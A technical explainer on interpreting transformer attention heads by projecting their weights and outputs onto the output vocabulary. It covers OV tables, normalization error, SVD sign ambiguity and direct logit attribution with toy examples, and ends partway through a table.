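# Interpreting attention heads from the tokens they promote and suppress

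## Attention heads, the residual stream and the output vocabulary

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It copies information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019) has 144 heads, and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B (2024) has 5,120. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, but engineers don't assign each head a job, so researchers have to find out afterwards what any one head contributes. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this by working backwards from a network's weights and internal activity.

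One way to interpret an attention head is to translate its output into a score for each word or word fragment in the model's output vocabulary. Analysts read the highest-scoring entries as what the head promotes and the lowest-scoring ones as what it suppresses. If "Paris" scores highest when a head attends to "France", and "Cairo" does when it attends to "Egypt", an analyst has some reason to think that the head supplies capitals.

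### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. How a word is divided can depend on whether a space precedes it. In an example from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), "Ralph" is one token with a space in front of it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. Llama-3.1 has about 130,000, according to *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024).

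The embedding matrix E turns tokens into vectors. It has one row per token, and each row has d numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small). GPT-2 adds a second vector to this row to mark the token's position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that most newer models instead encode position inside the attention computation.

From then on the model keeps one running vector at each position, the residual stream. Every layer has an attention part, made up of several heads, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts compute a vector from the stream and add it back in. Nothing overwrites the stream, and a component can delete something only by adding its negative. At the last layer the vector is therefore a plain sum:

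x_final = token embedding + position vector + all head outputs + all feed-forward outputs

The unembedding matrix U, with d rows and one column per token, turns this vector into predictions. The product x_final·U contains one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2, U is the transpose of the embedding matrix E. Other models learn the two matrices separately.

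### One head through a forward pass

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", with one token per word, and consider one head in a middle layer of the network. Let x_i be the residual stream at the current position, "is", and let x_j be the residual stream at any position up to and including "is".

The head first settles which positions to draw on. It computes a score for each position j,

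x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ / √d_head,

where W_QK is the head's QK matrix and d_head is the head's internal width, 64 in GPT-2 Small. A softmax over these scores gives attention weights a_ij that add up to 1. In this made-up case "France" gets 0.9 and the other four tokens share the rest.

The OV matrix, W_OV, determines what the head writes. The head multiplies each x_j by it and adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights:

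h_i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_OV

Nine tenths of the weight in h_i therefore falls on whatever W_OV makes of the stream at "France". The model adds h_i to the stream at "is", and the head is done. W_OV has 768 × 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, but it is the product of two narrow matrices and can transmit at most 64 independent directions. (Some papers write it W_VO. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, which reverses the order of every product.)

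The two matrices have separate functions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the current token affects only how much weight each source token receives, and that once this weight is fixed, the source's contribution depends on the source alone. An analyst can therefore study W_OV without running the model on any text. The separation also limits what the head can express. In their one-layer models, a head that raises "mind" in "keep … in mind" and "bay" in "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one term sets how much the head attends to "keep" and a separate term sets which outputs "keep" promotes. Similarly, a list computed from W_OV doesn't show when the head attends to "France".

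In standard descriptions of the transformer, a layer concatenates the results of all its heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, which obscures each head's separate output. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block and adding the products gives an identical result, so each head has its own output to examine.

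### Why a head's output has a score for every token

Since x_final is a sum, multiplying it by U is the same as multiplying each part by U and adding the results. Multiplying a head's output h by U is called vocabulary projection. The result, h·U, has one entry per token, which is the amount the head adds directly to that token's logit.

It would be exact if the model did not normalize the stream just before U. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, for which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula

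LN(x) = ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean. An analyst can fold subtracting μ and applying γ and β into the neighbouring weights. The division by σ can't be folded in this way, because σ depends on the whole stream, including the output of the head under study.

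The usual remedy is to record σ during a real run and treat it as a constant. Every score in the head's list is then divided by the same number, so the order of the tokens stays as it was. The sizes are less trustworthy. Removing the head would change σ to some other value σ′, and the stream that reaches U (leaving the mean aside) would change by

h/σ′ + x·(1/σ − 1/σ′)

The second term is a multiple of the entire stream, so it rescales what all the other components wrote and is unrelated to the head's own list. Baroni and colleagues measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. For each head, they compared the frozen-σ estimate with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. The two differed by 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% interval of 30% to 66%. In a version of the model that they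 had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero. Frozen-σ scores therefore rank a head's tokens reliably but give only a rough estimate of how strongly the head moves them.

### What "promote" and "suppress" mean

Let s_w be the score that a head gives to token w, and p(w) the probability that w would have without the head. With σ held constant, the probability with the head is

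p′(w) = p(w) · exp(s_w) / Z, where Z = Σ_v p(v) · exp(s_v)

Adding 10 to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(10), so the probabilities don't change. A raw score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores. The head multiplies the odds of token a against token b by exp(s_a − s_b), whatever the other tokens' scores are.

The scores therefore need centring, which means subtracting their average over the vocabulary from each score. Subtracting the average column of U from every column does this for all heads at once. Centring does not change the order of the list, but it makes the signs meaningful, because a positive score now marks a token that the head promotes more than the average token.

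Even then, a positive score does not guarantee that the token becomes more likely. Token w gains probability exactly when s_w is greater than log Z, a threshold that depends on what the rest of the model was already predicting. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used an equation of the same form for feed-forward layers and concluded that a score above zero raises a token's probability and a score below zero lowers it. That conclusion holds only if Z stays fixed, but Z changes with the scores.

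A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see the difference.

| Token | Logit without the head | Probability without | Head's raw score | Centred score | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 66.5% | 5 | +2 | 88.0% |
| London | 1 | 24.5% | 4 | +1 | 11.9% |
| banana | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | −3 | 0.1% |

Two of the three tokens lose probability, even though none of the raw scores is negative. "London" loses half of its share because its centred score of +1 is below the threshold, log Z, which is about 1.7 on the same scale. "Paris" has a higher score and takes some of that share. The odds of "London" against "banana", however, rise from under 3 to 1 to nearly 150 to 1. So the head promotes "London" relative to "banana" and to the average token, but still makes it less likely than before. In practice, analysts call the tokens at the top of the list "promoted" and those at the bottom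 "suppressed", which describes only their rank.

### Where the method came from

In 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist popularized the idea of reading a transformer's intermediate states through its own output matrix, with a method called the logit lens. It took GPT-2's residual stream at an intermediate layer, treated it as if it were the final layer's output, and converted it to logits. The middle layers often yielded reasonable guesses at the next token, which later layers refined. But the logit lens decodes everything that has accumulated in the stream up to that point, so it cannot show which component contributed what.

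In 2021, Elhage and colleagues shifted the analysis from the state of the residual stream to individual heads. If the stream at the source position is still close to the token's embedding, a head amounts to a table M = E·W_OV·U (in row-vector notation), with a row for each token it might attend to and a column for each token it might promote. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. They derived this for models with one or two layers and no feed-forward layers, and they left out normalization.

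In 2022 Geva and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to feed-forward layers, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in the weights. They asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of sampled vectors. One vector in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. The students could assign 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, against 16% for random vectors of similar size, which is a fair measure of how readily people find patterns in noise. When the students looked at the output of whole layers instead of single vectors, the share fell to about 12%, excluding stopwords and punctuation. A sum of vectors can be hard to interpret even when the individual vectors are not, which is a reason to examine attention heads one at a time too.

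*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to all of a transformer's weights, including the QK and OV matrices, mostly in GPT-2 Medium. The early evidence thus comes from models that were small even at the time. Elhelo and Geva's 2024 study covered six models, up to Llama-3.1 70B.

### The assumption of shared coordinates

Every head has some direct effect on the logits, because whatever it adds to the residual stream eventually reaches U, whichever layer the head is in. Reading the resulting list of tokens as an account of what the head does requires a further assumption, that vectors inside the network share the coordinates of the output vocabulary. For example, the direction that U converts into a high score for "Paris" must also represent "Paris" in the layers in between. Dar and colleagues explicitly assume that a head's output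 is meaningful in vocabulary terms because the model adds it to the residual stream, and then check whether the results support this assumption.

The residual stream's additive design supports reading a head's output through the unembedding matrix U. The architecture doesn't rotate the stream between layers, so a vector from layer 5 reaches U intact, together with everything that later components have added. However, the middle layers don't have to encode information in the form that U requires. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the others free to carry information between layers. If a head's output matters mainly to a later head, the tokens it promotes and suppresses may be a side effect.

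Later work gives more reason for caution, especially in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes this partly to features changing form from layer to layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) replaces the logit lens with a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how a small change in one layer's vector alters the final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts, and applies that correction before U.

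Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models of GPT-2 Small's size and projected the output of each attention layer onto the vocabulary. At every layer, the average angle between the result and the model's final logits was between 75° and 96°, and he concludes that attention works in directions that U discards. The measurement is narrower than this conclusion because it combines all the heads in a layer, and a right angle means only that their combined scores do not resemble the final logits. A single head could still have a sharp and accurate list of promoted and suppressed tokens.

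Such lists raise three questions. The first is what a given head does, and whether the model would behave differently without it. The second is whether two separately trained models contain matching heads. Models with the same tokenizer share a vocabulary even when their internal vectors are unrelated, and Dar and colleagues proposed comparing them in that vocabulary space. The third is whether the tokens on a list mean what they appear to mean, or whether two heads can promote the same words while performing different functions.

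## Token lists computed from a head's weights

Computing the table M = E·W_OV·U for a head takes two matrix multiplications. Choosing which version of the table to compute and which few entries to read is harder, and different choices can produce almost entirely different lists of promoted and suppressed tokens for the same head.

### Deriving the table

Two simplifications turn the formula for a head's output, h_i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_OV, into a table. Let the head give all of its attention to one position, so that the sum has a single term with weight 1. And let the residual stream at that position contain nothing but the embedding of the token there, e_s, which is row s of E. The head then writes e_s·W_OV into the stream, and vocabulary projection turns this into a score for every token:

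m_s = e_s · W_OV · U

Replacing the single row e_s with the whole matrix E does the same for every source token at once, which gives M = E·W_OV·U. Row s contains the scores of all output tokens when the head attends to token s. Column t shows which source tokens lead the head to promote token t. The entry where they cross is

M_st = e_s · W_OV · u_t

where u_t is column t of U. It is the amount that token t's logit gains when the head attends fully to token s. If the head divides its attention among several positions, its list is the average of their rows, weighted by attention.

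Patterns across many entries of M matter more than any single entry. Elhelo and Geva note that a head that copies certain tokens should have high scores along the diagonal, where the source and output tokens are the same. They also note that the rows for country names may show what geographical knowledge a head encodes.

An analyst can compute any single row of the table without storing the whole table. W_OV is the product of two narrow matrices, W_V, which has 64 columns in GPT-2 Small, and W_O, which has 64 rows. The analyst only needs to store E·W_V and W_O·U, about 6.4 million numbers in total, and multiply them to get the row. Each of the table's 50,257 rows is therefore a weighted sum of the same 64 lists, which are the rows of W_O·U.

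Papers differ on whether source tokens label the rows or the columns of the matrix. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so source tokens label the columns. Dar and colleagues use row vectors, so source tokens label the rows, as they do here, but according to a technical note in their paper, they transpose the matrix before listing pairs as (input, output). Their printed pairs, such as "Saudi" with "Arabia", make most sense with the source first. Anyone reproducing such lists should check the order on a pair whose direction is obvious.

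### A case with two dimensions and four tokens

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the output tokens are "France", "Paris", "Japan" and "Tokyo". Let E(France) = (1, 0) and E(Japan) = (0, 1), and let W_OV be 2I, which doubles any vector. The columns of U are (−1, 0) for "France", (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, −1) for "Japan" and (0, 1) for "Tokyo".

When the head attends to "France", it writes (1, 0)·2I = (2, 0). The dot product of this vector with the "Paris" column is 2, with the "France" column −2, and with the other two columns 0. The same steps for "Japan" give the second row of interest.

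| Head attends to | France | Paris | Japan | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 |

The head promotes the capital of the country it attends to and suppresses the country's own name. The "Paris" column shows that the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France" but not when it attends to "Japan". If the head gives three quarters of its attention to "France" and one quarter to "Japan", it adds 1.5 to "Paris" and 0.5 to "Tokyo", and subtracts 1.5 from "France" and 0.5 from "Japan".

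With W_OV = −2I, every entry changes sign. Attending to "France" would then promote "France" by 2 and suppress "Paris" by 2.

### Variants of the table

In GPT-2, U is Eᵀ, so Dar and colleagues computed the table as E·W_OV·Eᵀ. The Pythia models, which EleutherAI released in 2023, have separate input and output matrices. For such models, Elhelo and Geva use U on the output side, as Elhage and colleagues suggested.

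In the toy model, the output vector for "France" is the negative of its embedding. Using Eᵀ in place of U would therefore give "France" a score of +2 instead of −2 in the France row, and a head that suppresses the country's name would appear to copy it.

There is a reason to keep the two matrices separate in real models. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which passes each embedding straight to the unembedding matrix. At best, E·U approximates how often one token follows another, so that "Barack" gives "Obama" a high score. If U were Eᵀ, the product would be symmetric, and "Obama" would give "Barack" the same score.

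A second variant changes the input side. By the time a head in a later layer attends to a token, the first feed-forward layer has already processed it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, therefore replace E with the "effective embedding", the output of the first feed-forward layer when it receives only the token's embedding. They remove the first layer's attention, so the result depends on that token alone. The table becomes

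M_eff = FF₀(E) · W_OV · U

where FF₀ is the first feed-forward layer.

Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Small. They ran it on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 documents and subtracted the original embedding from the stream just after the first feed-forward layer had added its output. The average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, went from 3.047 to 3.044, so removing the original embedding did not make predictions worse on average. This doesn't establish that every head ignores the original embedding. The result also comes from a model with tied embedding and unembedding matrices, where the first layer may also have to separate a token's input role from its output role. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless uses the same construction in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 to find heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday".

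The effective embedding is a simplification of what a head in layer 10 receives. McDougall and colleagues tested this on a single head. At positions the head attended to heavily, they kept only the part of its input that lies along the effective embedding. The head's attention to those positions, which averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. The median fall was 0.06 when they replaced the effective embedding with the residual stream from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and the marker at the start of the text. These figures concern what the head attends to rather than what it writes, but the QK and OV matrices take their input from the same stream.

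This head suppresses tokens that it attends to. In M_eff, the table computed from its weights, 84.70% of GPT-2's tokens have their own score among the ten lowest in their row. In web text, when a source token received more than a tenth of the head's attention, it was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of cases. Approximation error may not explain the whole gap. The table counts every token once, while running text is full of common words, and the head fails to suppress some of these, such as "of" and "the".

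Dar and colleagues leave out normalization because, they say, it changes a vector's size but not its direction. That is true of the division by σ, but the learned vector γ scales some coordinates more than others and can reorder a token list. McDougall and colleagues avoid this problem by folding γ into the neighbouring weights before they compute M.

Elhelo and Geva also mention a 2023 study of GPT-2 Small by Wang and colleagues, which applies the final normalization to each row of E·W_OV before multiplying by U. Dividing each row by its own σ puts all the rows on one scale, but it also discards information about how strongly the head responds to each source token. A token for which the head writes almost nothing gets scores as large as one for which it writes a lot.

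Biases are fixed vectors that some models add after a matrix multiplication, and M omits them. Since attention weights add up to 1, the value bias b_V contributes b_V·W_O to the head's output regardless of which tokens the head attends to. Including it would add one fixed list of scores, b_V·W_O·U, to every row of M. This would not change the differences between rows, but it could change the top ten tokens within a row. The output bias belongs to the whole attention layer, so it can't be attributed to any single head. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge the omission of biases as a limitation, though they found that scores from M still correlate well with heads' outputs during real runs.

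### Dar and colleagues' projection framework

The derivation so far requires the source position to hold something close to an embedding. Dar and colleagues arrive at the same table without that requirement. They take any vector x from the stream, translate it into vocabulary scores x·U, and translate it back with a matrix U′ chosen so that U·U′ = I. Inserting this pair of steps before W_OV changes nothing:

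x · W_OV · U = (x · U) · (U′ · W_OV · U)

The second bracket is a table with one row and one column per token. It converts the vocabulary scores of the head's input into the vocabulary scores of its output. In GPT-2, choosing U′ = Uᵀ = E makes this table equal to M. The France row then has a slightly different meaning. It gives what the head writes for each unit of "France" score in its input, whatever token is at that position.

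The transpose isn't a true inverse, however. The pseudo-inverse U⁺ is, and it satisfies U·U⁺ = I exactly. Dar and colleagues chose the transpose because nobody reads a list of 50,000 scores. An analyst keeps the top k, and the discarded entries may have carried most of the information. They therefore asked how well the truncated lists preserve the product of two vectors x and y, that is, whether

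keep_k(x · U) · keep_k(U′ · y) ≈ x · y

where keep_k sets everything to zero except the k entries with the largest absolute values. With 300 random vectors and k = 1,000, the agreement across all pairs scored 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse is exact only when every entry is present.

There is also a theoretical argument for the transpose. If the entries of U were independent random numbers with mean zero, U·Uᵀ would be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, with a relative error that shrinks as one over the square root of the vocabulary size. Dar and colleagues acknowledge that trained embeddings aren't like this, because their vectors cluster in some directions. The case for the transpose therefore depends on the measurements, which are mixed. In GPT-2 Medium, the transpose did better for lists of 10 to 500 tokens, but the pseudo-inverse did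 about as well on vectors taken from the residual stream during real runs, so the transpose is at least no worse for short lists. Dar and colleagues also report that the order reverses from k = 512 upwards, which is hard to reconcile with the scores at k = 1,000.

### Choosing which entries to read

The simplest way to select token pairs is to take the largest entries in the whole table. Dar and colleagues listed the top 50 pairs for heads in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, and printed the lists for some of them. One head in layer 19 pairs the first letter of a word with the word's last token, as in "G" with "vernment" and "W" with "nesday". Another, in layer 16, links "India" to "Mumbai", "Chennai" and "Kerala". For some heads they removed pairs that matched a token with itself, and for others they kept only pairs whose tokens both occur in a collection of film reviews. Because they picked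 the heads by hand, the examples show that some heads produce readable lists but not how many do.

Elhelo and Geva identify two problems with this selection. First, a token with a long embedding vector gets large scores throughout its row. In the toy model, lengthening E(Japan) from (0, 1) to (0, 4) would raise the score for "Tokyo" from 2 to 8. "Japan" would then dominate the list, even though the head still treats both countries the same way.

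The other problem is repetition, since the top 50 entries can come from a handful of rows and so describe the head's effect on only a few tokens. In Dar and colleagues' list for a head in layer 18 of GPT-2 Medium, words such as "women", "girls" and "actresses" recur with first names such as "Marie", "Anne" and "Jane".

Reading the top k entries of one row at a time avoids the embedding-length problem, because changing the length of e_s scales the whole row and leaves its order unchanged. It suits an analyst who already has a hypothesis and wants to measure, for example, the share of countries whose capital appears in the top ten. Gould and colleagues narrow the comparison further, crediting a head with the step from "Monday" to "Tuesday" if "Tuesday" outscores the other days of the week. This is a much looser condition than outscoring nearly every token in the vocabulary.

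The length of the output vectors still affects the order within a row. An entry equals the length of e_s·W_OV times the length of u_t times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so tokens with long output vectors tend to appear at the top or bottom of many rows. McDougall and colleagues report that words such as "of" and "that" have shorter output vectors than average in GPT-2 Small, which makes them less likely to reach either end.

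For analysts without a hypothesis, Elhelo and Geva propose selecting source tokens first. They rank tokens by a saliency ratio,

‖e_t · W_OV‖ / ‖e_t‖

which is the length of the vector after the head's transformation divided by its length before. In the toy model the ratio is 2 for both countries and remains 2 when E(Japan) grows. They take the 30 tokens with the highest ratios and the five highest-scoring outputs for each, which gives 150 pairs per head. They did this for 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B.

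GPT-2's use of normalization also justifies the ratio. The model normalizes the stream before each attention layer, so a head never receives an embedding at its original length. If an embedding with mean zero passed through that step alone, and the weights already included γ, the length of the head's output would be exactly √d times the saliency ratio. The bias towards long embeddings therefore comes largely from leaving normalization out of M.

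In GPT-2 XL, the largest entries and the salient ones barely overlap, with an average Jaccard index of 0.01. The index is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so two lists of 150 pairs with this index would share about three. Both lists are correct extracts from the same table, but a description of what the head mainly does could depend almost entirely on which list the analyst reads.

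Saliency measures how much the head writes into the stream, including in directions that barely affect U's output, so a token can have high saliency and a nearly flat row of scores. Saliency also doesn't distinguish promotion from suppression. To find suppressed tokens, an analyst reads the top entries of −m_s, which are the bottom entries of the row. Elhelo and Geva's automatic procedure collected only the top entries of the row, though they note that it could be extended to suppression.

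### Splitting a head into simpler parts

A head that does several things at once may have confusing rows because each row adds the things together. Since W_OV is a product of W_V and W_O, it splits into as many simple parts as the head has internal dimensions:

W_OV = Σ_j v_j · o_j

Here v_j is column j of W_V and o_j is row j of W_O. Each part multiplies o_j by the number x·v_j. It is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line. Dar and colleagues call the vectors subheads. Each pair yields two token lists, one from E·v_j for the source tokens that activate the part and one from o_j·U for the output tokens it affects.

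In GPT-2 Medium, the top 100 tokens of v_j and o_j overlapped more than those of pairs shuffled within the same layer. Dar and colleagues also ran the model on 60 film reviews and looked at the subheads with the largest coefficients at each position. The token lists of these subheads covered more of the top tokens of the layer's output than of the top tokens of a randomly drawn stream vector. Both results suggest that the lists are at least somewhat related to what the model computes.

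They had less success when they fine-tuned the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. The changes in most types of weight vector yielded words of praise or blame, such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The changes in W_O and the corresponding output vectors of the feed-forward layers did not, although these are the vectors that the model adds to the residual stream. This may be because the fine-tuned model passed its final vector to a classifier instead of U, so the training objective did not depend directly on how the changes mapped to the vocabulary.

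Another weakness of subheads is that two heads can do the same thing on every input even if their subheads, and the token lists computed from them, are completely different. This is because, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R, replacing W_V with W_V·R and W_O with R⁻¹·W_O leaves W_OV unchanged.

The singular value decomposition removes this freedom by working from W_OV itself:

W_OV = Σ_i s_i · p_i · q_i

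The input directions p_i are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the output directions q_i. The singular values s_i are non-negative and sorted from largest to smallest, so the first k terms give the best rank-k approximation to W_OV. The tutorial *six and a half intuitions for svd* recommends the method for transformers because matrices like W_OV are large but have low rank.

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied singular value decomposition to attention heads and feed-forward layers. They projected the singular vectors onto the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting token lists. Elhelo and Geva object that this leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs. The toy model supports their objection. W_OV = 2I and W_OV = −2I can have the same output directions and singular values, since the minus sign can go into the input directions. A head that supplies capitals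 and a head that suppresses them would then have identical output lists and differ only in how each q_i is paired with its p_i.

Later work uses the same method but makes it less clear which directions to read. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) uses singular vectors to split feed-forward weights into interpretable rank-one parts, as an alternative to training a separate network to interpret the model. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compares the singular values of trained weight matrices with those expected from random ones. The largest values depart from the random pattern, as expected, but so do the smallest. Reading only the top few directions may therefore miss part of what the model has learned.

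### Which signs are meaningful

The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. Since (−p_i)·(−q_i) = p_i·q_i, reversing both vectors leaves W_OV unchanged, and software may return either version. In the toy model, q = (1, 0) gives "Paris" a score of +1 and "France" −1, while q = (−1, 0) gives "Paris" −1 and "France" +1, which swaps the top and bottom of the list. To tell which end the head promotes, the analyst also needs the sign of x·p_i. On real inputs, that sign can be positive for one source and negative for another, so the head can promote different ends of the list for different sources.

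Subheads have the same ambiguity. Signs can also differ between separately trained models, and Dar and colleagues used absolute correlations to compare such models.

Directions with equal singular values are even less certain. Both singular values of 2I are 2, so any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid choice. Choosing (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 gives one list with both capitals at the top and both countries at the bottom, and another with "Paris" and "Japan" at the top and "France" and "Tokyo" at the bottom. An analyst might label the first list "capitals" and find no theme in the second, although the head treats its two countries exactly as before. When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can similarly rotate their directions.

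A row of M doesn't have this problem. The model fixes e_s, W_OV and U, and reversing both p_i and q_i leaves their contribution to the row unchanged. For the France row, the part along the first direction contributes 2 · 1 · (+1) = 2 to "Paris" with one choice of signs and 2 · (−1) · (−1) = 2 with the other. Attention weights come from a softmax and are never negative, so attending to "France" can scale the row but can't reverse its signs.

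This guarantee holds only when the stream at the source position resembles e_s. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and feed-forward neurons clear information from the stream by writing its negative. If earlier components had added −2e_s at that position, the stream would hold −e_s there, and the head would promote the tokens its row lists as suppressed.

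## Token lists computed from a head's output on real text

A row of M describes what a head would write if the stream at the source position held only a token's embedding. Running the model on real text removes that assumption. The analyst records the vector h that one head adds to the stream at one position, multiplies it by U and ranks the tokens. This vector reflects where the head attended and what earlier layers had written there, and it includes the value bias that M omits. But the list describes the head only on that text.

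### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution uses these scores to divide the credit for a prediction among the model's components. With the final normalization written out, a head's score for token t is

DLA_t(h) = ((h − μ_h) / σ ⊙ γ) · u_t

Here μ_h is the mean of the entries of h, and σ is the standard deviation of the whole final stream, recorded during the same run. Because all components share this σ, their scores add up to the model's logit for t, apart from a constant due to β.

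The 49% error reported earlier for GPT-2 Small applies to this score. The error disappeared in the version without LayerNorm, but that version had also been trained further. Baroni and colleagues therefore trained another copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place. Its error was 58%, so the extra training does not explain the improvement.

To find out why a model preferred token a to token b, analysts use the logit difference, which is the logit of a minus the logit of b. It equals the logarithm of the odds of a against b. One head contributes

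DLA_a(h) − DLA_b(h) = ((h − μ_h) / σ ⊙ γ) · (u_a − u_b)

These scores need no centring because anything the head adds equally to every token cancels. In the earlier three-token example, the head gave "Paris" 5 and "London" 4, so it raised their logit difference by 1, from 1 to 2.

The error from holding σ fixed is also easier to predict here, because it is proportional to the logit difference that the rest of the model produces. It is small when the other components give the two tokens nearly equal logits. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so their 49% figure may not apply to differences.

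*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies the method to GPT-2 Small's errors in predicting the third letter of an acronym. The model was especially likely to fail when the correct letter was A or S. Projecting every head's output onto the logit-difference direction identified head 10 in layer 10 as the largest source of the errors. Because a logit difference compares only two letters, the paper also projects this head's output onto the directions of individual capital letters.

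### Prompts, positions and averages

A head writes a vector at every position. In "The capital of France is", only the vector at "is" contributes directly to the logits for the next word. The vector at "France" contributes directly to predicting the word after "France", and it can affect the prediction at "is" only if a head in a later layer moves its information there. A token list meant to explain the model's answer should therefore come from the vector at the last position.

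The choice of prompts can change what a head's token list appears to be about. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) decoded the output of head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several tasks. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", the top tokens included "cities" and "towns". They included "companies" and "firms" when the prompt asked which company produces the Mini E, and "countries" and "nations" when it asked where a national park is located. An analyst who used only the first prompt might have concluded that the head was specific to cities.

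With many prompts, the analyst must also decide whether to average the scores before ranking them or rank the tokens for each prompt first. Suppose a head produces these scores on two prompts:

| Prompt | Paris | Tokyo | city |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| The capital of Japan is | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

"City" has the highest average, although it is not the top token for either prompt. If the analyst instead counts only the top token for each prompt, "Paris" and "Tokyo" appear once each and "city" does not appear. Counting the top two tokens for each prompt puts "city" first again, with two appearances.

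The averages also depend on how much the head writes on each prompt. If the scores in the France row were three times as large, "Paris" would average 9 and "city" 8, but the counts would not change. Averaging the head's vectors and then multiplying by U gives the same list as averaging the scores, as long as the analyst first divides each vector by its own σ. Averaging works well for finding what the head writes on all the prompts, but it can fail to show that a head supplies a different answer each time.

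### Comparing weight-based lists with activity

Lists from weights would be of little use if they bore no relation to what happens when the model runs. The film-review experiment by Dar and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium. For every token in 60 reviews, and at every layer, they took the stream vector that the layer produced and found its 100 highest-scoring tokens. They then selected the m subheads in that layer with the largest coefficients at that token, and found the top 100 tokens for each subhead's weight vector. Their coverage measure is

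R_k = |top_k(stream) ∩ (top_k(subhead 1) ∪ … ∪ top_k(subhead m))| / k

with k = 100. A score of 0.3 would mean that 30 of the stream's top 100 tokens appear on at least one subhead's list. They calculated the score separately for the input vectors v_j and the output vectors o_j.

Some coverage is inevitable, because even random lists that didn't overlap would each cover about 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and adding more lists would raise the score. Real lists may also share tokens that score highly on almost any text. This is why Dar and colleagues used randomly drawn stream vectors as a baseline. The active subheads covered these random vectors less well. They present the scores in a chart without stating figures and conclude only that the lists reflect the stream "at least to some extent".

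This comparison does not isolate what the subheads wrote. The stream after a layer contains the output of all earlier layers, and a subhead becomes active because of what is in its input. A passage about music could put musical words into the stream and also activate subheads with musical lists, even if those subheads barely changed the stream's top 100. Comparing weights with the head's own output is more direct, and Elhelo and Geva's scores from M correlate with that output.

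### Selecting tokens jointly with Head Pursuit

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, replaced ranking with a method that selects tokens for a whole set of samples at once. They collect a head's output h_n for each sample n and approximate all of these vectors with a small shared set of token directions from U. The procedure, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, starts with the residuals r_n = h_n and selects the token t that maximizes

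Σ_n |r_n · u_t|

It then fits each h_n by least squares using a combination of all the tokens selected so far, subtracts this fit to get new residuals, and selects the next token. Once the procedure has selected "October", a near-duplicate such as "Oct" scores highly only if it explains something that "October" did not. A single step on a single sample is ordinary vocabulary projection, except that the formula uses absolute values.

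Basile and colleagues applied this to Mistral-7B, a 2023 language model, on trivia questions. They averaged each head's output over the tokens of a question before selecting tokens, so each list reflects a mix of positions. For comparison, they took the top five tokens for each sample and found which occurred most often.

| Head | Joint selection | Ranking each sample, then counting |
|---|---|---|
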